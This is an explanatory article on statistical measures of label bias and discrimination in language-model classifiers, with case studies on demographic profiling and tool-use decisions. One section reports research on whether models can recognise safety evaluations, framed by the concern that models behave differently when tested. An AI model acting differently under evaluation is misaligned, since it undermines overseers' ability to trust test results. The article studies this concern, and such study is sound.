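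$$\text{SE}(J) = \sqrt{\frac{r_{\text{yes}}(1-r_{\text{yes}})}{n_{\text{yes}}} + \frac{r_{\text{no}}(1-r_{\text{no}})}{n_{\text{no}}}} ,$$

where $n_{\text{yes}}$ and $n_{\text{no}}$ count the items of each kind. If one of them is small, its term dominates, and adding more items of the other kind hardly helps. For B, the balanced 200 questions give a standard error of 0.07. A set of 1,000 questions with only 20 "no" items gives 0.11, so a J of 0.2 would be within two standard errors of zero despite the five times larger test.

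A test needs about 95 items per label to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a J of 0.2, like B's, at the usual 5 percent level, and about 390 per label for a J of 0.1. If a rare label has only ten items, a single answer or a mistake in the answer key moves that label's accuracy by 10 points. The chi-square approximation becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five. Shuffling still works with counts that small, as does Fisher's exact test, which computes the probabilities directly from all the tables with the same row and column totals.

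### GPT-3.5 and the dating profiles

*Language Models Model Us* (2024), a research post from the MATS training programme in AI safety, asked how much a language model can infer about the author of a text. GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, read about 300 words per person from essays that OkCupid users had written for their dating profiles in 2012. It then had to give the author's gender, sexuality, education, ethnicity and age, the last only as "30 or under" or "over 30". Most runs used 300 profiles. The post compares each result with a baseline:

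| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier | GPT-3.5 Brier | Recalibrated Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Age | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The model identified gender far more accurately than any guesser could. The post had already excluded profiles with words that reveal gender, which lowered accuracy by only two points. Accuracy was still 80 percent on student essays about set topics, where writers have less reason to describe themselves.

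Sexuality looks like a failure, 26 points below the baseline. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-3.5 could see nothing in the essays that bore on it, but 67 percent is compatible with quite good discrimination. In the full set of profiles, Kim and Escobedo-Land counted 51,606 straight users out of 59,946, or 86 percent. A sample of 300 with the same mix has 258 straight authors and 42 gay or bisexual ones. Treating "gay or bisexual" as one label for simplicity, here are two ways to get 201 of the 300 right:

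| | Straight authors labelled correctly | Gay or bisexual authors labelled correctly | Total correct | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good discrimination | 165 of 258 | 36 of 42 | 201 | 0.50 |
| No discrimination | 190 of 258 | 11 of 42 | 201 | 0.00 |

In the first case the model finds most of the minority but also mislabels 93 straight authors as gay or bisexual. In the second its labels are unrelated to the authors' orientation. To tell which happened, one needs to know how many straight authors and how many gay or bisexual authors the model labelled gay or bisexual. The accuracy does show that GPT-3.5 used the minority labels more often than the sample warranted, because with 99 errors and only 42 minority authors, it must have mislabelled at least 57 straight authors.

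### The Brier score, and a baseline that doesn't fit

The post's main measure is the *Brier score*, which grades the probabilities instead of the final answers:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\,(p_{ik} - o_{ik})^2 .$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gave label $k$ on item $i$, and $o_{ik}$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. With two labels, an even split scores 0.50 on every item. Putting 90 percent on the right label scores 0.02, and putting 90 percent on the wrong one scores 1.62, so a confident error scores much worse than an even split.

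The natural baseline is a forecaster who predicts the base rates for every item. This forecaster scores $1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2$, which is about 0.13 for a label with a 93 percent base rate. The published baseline for sexuality is 0.29.

A footnote in *Language Models Model Us* explains the gap. The constant forecast came from a Gallup poll of the general population, with 92.4 percent straight, 3.7 percent gay and 4.3 percent bisexual. This forecast scores 0.009 on a straight author and about 1.78 on a gay or bisexual author. It would average 0.29 if about 16 percent of the sampled authors were gay or bisexual, which would not be unusual for a random sample of 300 from a site where 14 percent are. The sample is therefore very unlikely to have been 93 percent straight, and always answering "straight" would have been right about 85 percent of the time.

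Other rows have similar problems. Sixty percent of the site's users were men, so always guessing the most common label would score about 60 percent on gender, not 50.4. The education baseline of 0.58 is worse than the 0.50 that forecasting an even split would score. If 60.2 percent of the sample had the most common ethnicity, no constant forecast could score below 0.48, yet the table gives 0.44. The gender result still holds, since 86 percent is well above 60. But a baseline has to be calculated from the test set, because it is meant to show what guessing would have scored on those items.

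GPT-3.5 could tell younger authors from older ones to some extent, although the post groups age with sexuality as an attribute on which the model guessed no better than the baseline. Its accuracy was 66 percent on 300 profiles that split roughly evenly at age 30. That is more than four standard errors above 53.2 percent, and a model that always gave the same answer could not have reached it. But its Brier score, 0.53, was slightly worse than a coin flip's, because its probabilities were much too extreme when it was wrong.

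Recalibration supports this reading. The post used isotonic regression, which replaces each of the model's probabilities with the frequency at which such probabilities turned out right. The new values never fall as the original probabilities rise, so the method can't reverse the order of two items and adds no discrimination. The Brier score fell to 0.31 for age and 0.17 for gender, while accuracy on each changed by one point.

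For sexuality, the recalibrated Brier score of 0.18 is inconsistent with the 70 percent accuracy that the post gives after recalibration. A fully calibrated forecaster who picks the likeliest label is right $\max_k p_k$ of the time, on average. Since $\sum_k p_k^2$ is never larger than $\max_k p_k$, accuracy must be at least 1 minus the Brier score, or 82 percent here. The score alone would be evidence of discrimination, because it is well below the roughly 0.25 that the best constant forecast would get on the site's mix. Given the inconsistency, the sexuality results can't show whether the model can tell the labels apart until someone tabulates its answers by true label.

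### Profiling by newer models

In more recent work, models can often infer gender and country from a long sample of someone's writing, but they do much worse at inferring race or age from a short one. Several of these results also look different when compared with the right guessing baseline.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, had survey data on 1,000 Twitter users and asked three models to infer each user's traits from a post averaging 92 characters. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered, and got race right 79 percent of the time. But 79 percent of the users were White, so answering "White" every time would have been just as accurate. Claude was right for 96 percent of White users, 17 percent of Black users, 22 percent of Hispanic users and 0 to 3 percent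 of users in each remaining group.

Pagan and colleagues rightly conclude that the high accuracy comes from the make-up of the panel, but their per-label figures also show some discrimination. Claude answered "White" for 96 percent of White authors, but for at most 83 percent of Black authors and 78 percent of Hispanic authors. If the answered posts have the same mix as the panel, kappa is at least 0.14, about the same as model B's on the 80 percent set. The figures for the smallest groups are weak evidence because the groups are so small. Only 17 authors were Asian, and a model that could recognise 16 percent of Asian authors would still miss all 17 about one time in 20. On gender, accuracy alone shows discrimination, since Claude scored 69 percent and always guessing the most common label would score 54 percent.

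Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave GPT-4o and o3 the usernames of 1,384 survey participants and let them look up the accounts. All but one of the accuracies were above 50 percent, which the paper calls substantially above chance because most of the attributes had three or four classes. That comparison assumes a guesser who picks each class equally often. However, one age class covered 25 to 64, in a survey whose median age was 33, and the paper had merged three of the five political categories into "moderate" and three of the five social classes into "middle". A classifier that gave every participant the same answer might well pass 50 percent on all three attributes. In a smaller test on 27 invented accounts, a web-browsing version of Llama 3 never answered "female", and its accuracy on gender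 was barely above one half.

The margins are wider when the model has more text. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B read people's chatbot conversations after the removal of everything they had explicitly disclosed about themselves. Its weighted F1 scores, which average over the labels in proportion to their frequency, were 0.76 for gender, 0.86 for country and 0.51 for age, against majority-class baselines of 0.52, 0.26 and 0.23. A constant responder whose label has base rate $\pi$ has an accuracy of $\pi$ but a weighted F1 of only $2\pi^2/(1+\pi)$, so the baseline of 0.52 corresponds to being right about 66 percent of the time, and 0.26 to about 43 percent. The lead on gender is therefore smaller than it looks, though the lead on country is still large.

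*Beyond the Name* (2026) removed identifying details from résumés and held the listed languages constant, but nine open models could still infer the writer's ethnocultural group. With the plainest cues, all nine identified the group every time, which a preference for one group could not produce. With the faintest cues, their success ranged from 9 to 69 percent, and they tended to name a group rather than abstain.

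Some designs avoid the need to choose a guesser. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, gave models transcripts from two podcast speakers and asked them to score from 0 to 100 how likely the two were to share a trait. They set the threshold so that the error rate was the same for matching and non-matching pairs, which removes any lean towards "same" or "different". When the transcripts came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini's error rate for sex was 37.7 percent, so it was right on about 62 percent of both kinds of pair. Accuracy for age was near chance, but a model had estimated the age labels from the audio. A majority of human listeners agreed with those labels on only 64 percent of recordings, compared with 98 percent for sex, and labels that noisy would hide some real ability.

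*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) removed the effect of label preference by making the models use every label exactly once. Each model read three students' handwritten exam answers about happiness and matched them to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Each label's base rate and predicted share were therefore one third, so the three guessers all have an expected accuracy of one third. Claude Fable 5 got 94 percent right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 63 percent, while Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 ranged from 35 down to 23 percent.

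Lee chose texts that go against stereotype: the teenager's is the most formal, and the 45-year-old's is about hockey tickets. GPT-4o matched all three wrongly in 24 of 42 sessions, where random matching would average 14. Its answers depended on what it read, but formal prose led it to the wrong author. With so many sessions, each model's habits on these texts are quite certain, but three texts are too few to estimate how well the models judge age in general. When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for a free estimate, Claude Fable 5 placed the teenager correctly, within three years or inside a stated range, in only 26 percent of trials.

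## Average probabilities, compared label by label

Confusion matrices and guessing baselines use only the label a model gives. An answer with a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.99, and a shift in probability toward the correct label doesn't count unless it changes the answer. An evaluator who has the probabilities can average them separately for each true label to detect these smaller shifts.

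### Where a label is right and where it is wrong

Suppose a model sorts texts into three classes, A, B and C. The evaluator takes all the texts whose true label is A and averages the probability that the model gave to each of the three labels, then does the same for the B texts and the C texts. The averages form a grid:

| True label | Mean probability of A | Mean probability of B | Mean probability of C |
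|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

On the diagonal, where each label is right, A looks best by far. But the model gives A nearly as much probability on texts that belong to B or C. The *average-probability baseline* of a label is its mean probability on the items where it is wrong. For A this is the mean of 0.50 and 0.54, or 0.52. Subtracting it from the mean where the label is right leaves the label's gain:

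| Label | Mean where right | Mean where wrong | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.105 |

The label with the highest probability is the one that depends least on the text. In symbols, with $\bar p_y(a)$ for the mean probability of label $a$ on items with true label $y$, and $n$ labels,

$$\text{gain}(a) = \bar p_a(a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y \neq a} \bar p_y(a).$$

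This gives every wrong class the same weight. Pooling all the wrong items instead would let the most common class dominate the baseline.

With two labels, both have the same gain because their probabilities sum to 1. This shared gain equals the J that the model would get if it sampled each answer from its probabilities. With more labels, the mean of the gains (0.095 here) is the balanced accuracy of answers sampled this way, rescaled so that chance accuracy scores 0.

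Most evaluations take the most likely label instead of sampling one, so the average probabilities don't determine the answers. If the model above gave every text exactly its row's average probabilities, it would answer A every time. Its J for any pair of classes would then be 0, even though its probabilities for B and C change with the text. The 0.32 for label B on B texts could also come from a model that gives B a probability of 0.95 on three in ten of those texts and 0.05 on the rest, and that model would get 30 percent of the B texts right. Only the confusion matrix or the individual probabilities would distinguish these cases.

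Gains also shrink when a preference is strong. Suppose there are two labels, and the evidence moves the log-odds of "yes" to 1 above the model's constant $b$ on "yes" items and 1 below it on "no" items. With $b = 0$, the mean probabilities of "yes" are 0.73 and 0.27, a gain of 0.46. With $b = -5$, they are 0.018 and 0.0025, a gain of under 0.02. Comparing average log-odds instead gives a difference of 2 in both cases, but a few extreme items can dominate the average.

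### BiasScore and the spread of per-label accuracy

The columns of the same grid measure label preference. Averaging each column gives 0.53 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.25 for C, where a model with no preference would have a third for each. Reif and Schwartz turn the difference into a single number, the *BiasScore*:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\,\bar p(a) - \frac{1}{n}\right|, \qquad \bar p(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\bar p_y(a).$$

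For the grid, this is half the sum of 0.197, 0.113 and 0.083, or about 0.20. About a fifth of the total probability would have to move from A to the other two labels to make the three averages equal.

The order of averaging matters when a test has uneven numbers of each label. On a test with 80 A texts, 10 B texts and 10 C texts, a perfect classifier's plain average over all 100 texts would be 0.8 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. That would give a BiasScore of 0.47, although the model only answered correctly. Averaging within each true label first gives each label an average of one third and a BiasScore of 0. This method requires items with known true labels. Fei and colleagues had earlier measured preference on artificial inputs such as random words, but they used some of the same inputs to correct the model, so they couldn't tell how much preference remained afterwards. Reif and Schwartz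 set aside real test items to measure it.

BiasScore contains no information about discrimination. If all three rows of the grid were 0.53, 0.22 and 0.25, the BiasScore would still be 0.20, but every gain would be zero.

Because a small tilt in the averages can decide every answer, Reif and Schwartz pair BiasScore with a measure of the answers themselves, the *relative standard deviation* of per-label accuracy (RSD). If $\text{acc}_i$ is the accuracy on items with true label $i$ and $\text{acc}$ the accuracy on the whole test, then

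$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{acc}_i - \text{acc})^2}.$$

On the balanced test of 200 questions, model A was 90 percent accurate on one label and 30 percent on the other, or 60 percent overall, so its RSD is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. Model B, with 60 percent accuracy on both labels, has an RSD of 0, and model C, which always gives the same answer, has an RSD of 1.

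Dividing by accuracy is meant to make easy and hard tasks comparable, but it also makes RSD depend on things other than label preference. A classifier that always gives the same answer on a balanced test with $n$ labels has an RSD of $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 1 with two labels and 2 with five. On a test where 90 percent of the items are "no", always answering "no" gives 0.71 and always answering "yes" gives 6.4. If accuracy rises by the same amount on every label, RSD falls even though the gap between the labels hasn't changed.

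### Ten models before and after instruction tuning

Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to all 279 of their tasks, which ranged from sentiment analysis to irony detection and had up to 1,000 test items each. The ten models, all from 2023, were two sizes of Llama-2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions.

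With at most two solved examples in the prompt, every Llama-2 model had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and the base models were around 0.9. On a balanced two-label task, a model that always gave the same answer would score close to 0.9. Adding examples reduced the preference, up to about eight examples. RSD stayed fairly high on 18 tasks with interchangeable labels such as "A" and "B", so the labels' meanings don't fully explain the preference. The mix of labels in the examples doesn't fully explain it either, because on 197 two-label tasks, changing the mix among the eight examples made little difference until one label had more than three quarters of them.

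Instruction tuning moved the two measures in opposite directions. These are the averages with eight examples, before and after tuning:

| Model | F1 | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.69 → 0.42 | 0.077 → 0.141 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.54 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.088 → 0.134 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.064 → 0.085 |

The tuned models are less biased as measured by RSD but more biased as measured by BiasScore. Reif and Schwartz infer that tuning made the models more confident on some classes but not others, and that a subtler bias therefore persists.

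A general rise in confidence could produce the same pattern. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions, 50 with the true label "yes" and 50 with the true label "no". It gets 40 of the "yes" items and 30 of the "no" items right, and gives each chosen answer a probability of 0.6. It answers "yes" 60 times, so its mean probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and its BiasScore is 0.02. After tuning, it gets 43 of the "yes" items and 36 of the "no" items right, and gives each chosen answer a probability of 0.95. It answers "yes" only 57 times, and its RSD falls from 0.14 to 0.09. But its mean probability of "yes" rises to 0.56, so its BiasScore triples to 0.06.

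When a model gives nearly all the probability to one label on every example, each label's average probability almost equals the share of answers it receives, so BiasScore measures how unevenly the model answers. But if the model spreads probability almost evenly across the labels, BiasScore can be close to zero even when the model gives the same answer every time. A difference in BiasScore between a base model and its tuned version can therefore reflect a change in confidence as well as in label preference.

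Another result in the paper fits this account. Reif and Schwartz tried five sets of eight examples on each task and picked the set with the lowest BiasScore. This raised F1 by about 0.04 over the average set for the tuned models in the table. It slightly lowered F1 for the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, as one would expect if BiasScore is a poor guide to a hesitant model's answers, but it raised F1 for base Llama-2 13B. Picking the set with the lowest RSD raised F1 for all six models, which is less surprising because RSD has accuracy in its denominator.

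Sampling error may have added to the divergence. Reif and Schwartz computed BiasScore from only 32 items per task, and chance errors can't cancel because the score sums absolute differences. A fully confident model that gets three quarters of the items right on each of two labels has no preference, but its BiasScore from 32 items would average about 0.06. If the model gave the same answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, its BiasScore would average about 0.01.

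Later work supports the part about confidence. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe compared three base models with their tuned versions on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured the entropy of the answer probabilities, scaled so that 1 means an even spread and 0 means everything on one option. The tuned version had lower entropy in all nine comparisons. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional questions, Mistral 7B's entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.33 while its accuracy stayed just under 60 percent, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 0.43 to 0.13 while its accuracy stayed just under 72 percent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that tuned models are worse calibrated than base models, whatever chat format the prompt uses. Neither paper computed BiasScore, so the link to the 2024 result is an inference.

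Bhatt and Ivanova left probabilities out of the measure and looked only at how far the shares of answers were from an even split. Among their 12 newer models, the larger and the tuned versions usually answered more evenly. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B was closer to an even split than the base version on all ten datasets. On one dataset, its distance from an even split was 0.036, compared with 0.185 for the base version. Tuning therefore seems to even out the answers, and the higher BiasScores are weak evidence of a hidden preference.

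### Emotions that barely change the output

In *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT*, Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B tweets that people had marked with any of 11 emotions. For each emotion, they split the tweets into those marked with it and those not, then averaged the model's score for the emotion word in each group.

The scores were logits, the raw numbers a model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. Logits suit this task because a tweet can be both angry and sad. Probabilities must sum to one, so two correct emotions would have to share that total.

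"Anger" and "joy" got much higher scores than "pessimism" and "anticipation". The scores for "anticipation" and "trust" were almost the same whether or not the tweet expressed the emotion. Zhao and colleagues call the uneven scores *prediction propensity bias* and the failure to respond *discriminative ability bias*. These correspond to the grid's column means and gains, respectively. "Bias" is an unfortunate name for the second, since a model that can't recognise trust in a tweet may have no preference for or against the word. The annotations may also contribute, because if people disagree about which tweets express trust, the scores for tweets with and without that label will overlap even for a perfect classifier. Both problems largely disappeared when the only labels were "positive" and "negative".

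The paper also reports what happened when the authors trained a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, against each problem. One addition to the training objective levelled the average scores across emotions. The other pushed apart the averages for tweets with and without each emotion. These are the resulting F1 scores, out of 100, on two emotion datasets:

| Addition to training | TweetEmotion | GoEmotions |
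|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.6 | 49.9 |
| Levelling only | 68.3 | 37.8 |
| Separating only | 73.6 | 54.6 |
| Both | 75.9 | 56.2 |

Levelling the average scores alone hardly helped on one dataset and made results considerably worse on the other. Equal averages don't help if the model can't match tweets to the emotions they express. Most of the improvement came from separating the two groups, and levelling then added a little.

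### A high average for "evaluation"

AI developers worry that models behave differently when they recognise a safety test, so they want to know how well models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, meaning ordinary use. After each transcript, the judge answered up to five closed questions, such as whether the interaction was likely part of a benchmark or came from a production setting. P(eval) is the share of these questions the judge answered with "evaluation". It is an average of answers, not a token probability, but one can compare it across true labels in the same way.

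For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together, P(eval) averaged more than 0.83 on transcripts from 13 benchmarks. This high average does not by itself show good recognition, because all of these transcripts are evaluations and a judge that called everything an evaluation would score 1.

A separate test in the paper gives a rough idea of the average probability when the label is wrong. Six judges each answered two questions about real coding sessions, and P(eval) averaged 0.41 for sessions in which a Claude model had done the work, 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. The baseline is clearly far from zero, but subtracting these averages from the 0.83 wouldn't give a proper gain, because the judges, the questions and the mix of transcripts were different.

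The baseline also depends on which deployment transcripts the test includes. The same judge would look better on a benchmark that took its real sessions mostly from Claude than on one that took them from Gemini. Li and colleagues traced most of this difference to the style of the replies rather than to the users' requests.

Their main measure is AUC, the chance that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a random deployment transcript. An AUC of 0.5 would mean no discrimination. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the judges could tell the two kinds apart, which the high average alone didn't show. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a gain depends on how far apart they are. If every evaluation transcript scored 0.52 and every deployment transcript 0.51, the AUC would be 1 and the gain would be 0.01.

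Li and colleagues chose AUC because asking "was this an evaluation?" may push a judge towards saying yes. If the question adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same, and so does the gain. They warn that the push may not be uniform. For example, it might affect ambiguous real conversations more than obvious tests. Scores are also capped at 1. A score from five questions can take only six values, and a strong push could move many real conversations and tests to 1, leaving them tied so that AUC could not separate them.

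An average over several questions can hide differences between their answers. On two of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but did so more than 89 percent of the time when asked where the interaction came from. A middling P(eval) on such transcripts wouldn't mean that the judge was unsure, since it may reasonably classify a realistic business task as practical in purpose and still identify its source as a benchmark.

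### Where the probabilities come from

When a provider doesn't release token probabilities, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested this on five text-classification datasets. They measured how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones, not how well it separates the classes. Confidence from ten samples had an AUC of 0.57, compared with about 0.76 for confidence from token probabilities.

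The sampling temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, probably explains part of the gap. Cook and Song set it to 0.5, which squares the token probabilities before rescaling them. A split of 0.9 to 0.1 becomes 0.988 to 0.012, so ten samples will usually all agree. Estimating the model's actual probabilities requires sampling at a temperature of 1. Averages over a group of items are much easier to estimate than the probability for a single item. With 100 items per true label, even one sample per item gives each mean in the grid to within about 0.10.

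A label's probability can be split across several tokens. For example, "Yes" with a space before it and "Yes" without one are different tokens, so Bhatt and Ivanova add their probabilities. An evaluator who counts only one of them may underestimate the probability of "yes" and wrongly conclude that the model prefers "no".

The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of the token probabilities, which puts long labels at a disadvantage. The usual remedy, length normalisation, takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Suppose a model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.20, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" 0.05, 0.90 and 0.99. The product for the longer label is 0.045, so "Sports" scores higher. The geometric mean is 0.35, so "Business & Finance" scores higher, mainly because its ending is easy to predict from its beginning. *Mitigating Label Length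 Bias in Large Language Models* found that when Llama 3.1 8B sorted questions by topic, it overused short labels such as "Sports" with the product and "Business & Finance" with the geometric mean. Scoring only the first token can't distinguish labels that start with the same token, such as "very positive" and "very negative".

Cook and Song compared several such rules and found that, with plain-text answers, accuracy was 72.3 percent under all of them. The choice may have mattered less because their prompts listed the permitted labels, unlike those in the label-length paper. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, still varied from 0.185 to 0.223 depending on the rule, so two evaluators could report the same accuracy but different average probabilities. Reif and Schwartz used length normalisation whenever a task's labels differed in length,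 so some of the BiasScore in tasks with labels such as "stereotype" and "anti-stereotype" may come from the scoring rule.

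## Sensitivity and criterion, the measures of signal detection theory

Models A and B both have a J of 0.2, but A may discriminate better than its J indicates. It answers "yes" to 80 percent of the questions, and rarely giving one of the two answers can keep J low. Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate how well A would do without its preference for "yes".

Radar researchers did much of the early work on the theory, and psychologists took it up in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example from medicine. In 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. They did so partly because some needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

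### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each item gives the model some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the model answers "yes" when that amount exceeds a threshold. The standard version also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, with one mean for items whose correct answer is "yes", another for items whose correct answer is "no", and the same standard deviation for both.

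The unit of measurement is that standard deviation, and zero is halfway between the two means. *Sensitivity*, d' (pronounced "dee prime"), is the distance between the means, so the "yes" items centre on +d'/2 and the "no" items on −d'/2. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold. A negative c is a lean towards "yes", because items with evidence somewhat below the midpoint still get a "yes".

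An evaluator with a confusion matrix can see neither quantity directly, but can see two rates. The *hit rate*, H, is another name for the per-label accuracy on "yes" items, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of "no" items that the model answers "yes". Each is the part of a bell curve that lies above the threshold:

$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right).$$

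Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. The inverse function, z, turns a share back into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Applying z to both equations and then subtracting or adding them gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

| Model | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c | Accuracy at a neutral threshold |
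|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.76 | −0.90 | 65% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 0 | 60% |

The last column is Φ(d'/2), the accuracy on both kinds of item when the threshold lies at the midpoint. B's threshold is already there. Moving A's threshold to the midpoint would raise its accuracy by about five points, so under this theory A is the better discriminator, even though it is more biased and both models score 60 percent.

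J doesn't show the difference because it shrinks as the threshold moves away from the middle. At an extreme threshold, nearly every item gets the same answer, so H and F are almost equal however far apart the two curves are. d' corrects for this, but the correction depends on the curves being bell-shaped. If the evidence were instead spread evenly over two overlapping ranges of the same width, J would stay constant as the threshold moved within the overlap, and A and B could be equally good. The d' estimates are also rough, with standard errors of about 0.22 and 0.18 for 200 questions. It would take around 1,000 questions for a gap of 0.25 to be two standard errors from zero.

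The criterion c equals −b/σ, where $b$ is the constant in the log-odds and σ is the standard deviation of $e(x)$ among items with the same true label. A general rise in confidence multiplies $b$ and σ by the same factor, so it changes neither c nor d'.

### All the thresholds at once

An evaluator who has the probabilities can try every threshold instead of relying on the one the model uses. The evaluator sorts the items by log-odds, counts everything above the first threshold as "yes", and records H and F, then lowers the threshold and repeats. Plotting H against F gives the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, which runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the model can't discriminate, the curve follows the diagonal, where H equals F.

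The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random "yes" item scores higher than a random "no" item. Computing it from scores doesn't require assuming that the scores are normally distributed. If the standard model holds, the AUC is Φ(d'/√2), which is 0.70 for A and 0.64 for B. An AUC calculated from d' with this formula depends on the same assumptions as d', so it can't test them.

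### Rates of 0 and 1

Model C always answers "yes", so H and F are both 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is the *log-linear rule*, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. This gives C a d' of 0 and a c of −2.58, and lowers A's d' only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.74.

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear rule with another common rule, which changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. The log-linear rule usually gave estimates closer to the true d', and its errors were always underestimates. Errors were largest for observers strongly biased toward one answer. In one simulation with 100 trials, a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.95, estimates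 under the 1/(2N) rule averaged 0.56. A low d' is therefore weak evidence of poor discrimination when the model almost always gives the same answer.

Uneven numbers of items cause a different problem. On a test with 600 "yes" items and 250 "no" items, the log-linear rule gives a classifier that always answers "yes" a d' of just over 0.25, because adding 0.5 to each count moves the rate for the smaller group further below 1.

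### Deciding whether to use a tool

A software agent can use a tool when it shouldn't, or fail to use one when it should. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark where a model can call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't help or answer directly. Google's gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini 0.64. Their criteria were +0.76 for gemma and −0.64 for Phi, with a tool call counted as the "yes" answer.

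Under the standard model, these figures imply a d' of about 1.0 for Gemma and 0.9 for Phi. They also imply that Gemma called the tool on about 40 percent of the requests that needed one and 10 percent of those that didn't, while Phi called it on roughly 86 and 58 percent. Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often, although a neutral threshold would raise balanced accuracy by only about five points for Gemma and three for Phi.

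Dong and colleagues also wanted to compare criteria on a scale with a fixed zero, so they built a diagnostic called FLIPACT. Each of its 1,880 questions describes an object in some physical state and asks whether using a certain tool on it would be wise. The state is an integer $v$, with 0 as normal. The tool has a direction δ (+1 or −1) and a strength μ from 1 to 3. The evidence for using it is the distance by which it brings the object closer to normal:

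$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + \delta\mu| .$$

The correct answer is "yes" if ΔU is above zero. Most tools appear in both a state they improve and a state they worsen, as in this set of four questions:

| State of the room | Humidifier | Industrial dehumidifier |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry | +2, "yes" | −3, "no" |
| Dangerously wet | −2, "no" | +3, "yes" |

A model that answers based on what a humidifier does, without using the information about the room, will get half of these right. Two language models annotated each tool's direction and strength, and a fixed rule determined the correct answers. No humans checked the annotations, but deliberately adding errors to them hardly changed the ranking of the tested models.

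For each of 44 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, the team fitted the curve

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \Delta U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\Delta U - \tau)}} .$$

The slope $a$ corresponds to d', and the crossing point τ, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, corresponds to c. A positive τ means that the model needs more evidence to answer "yes" than the rule requires.

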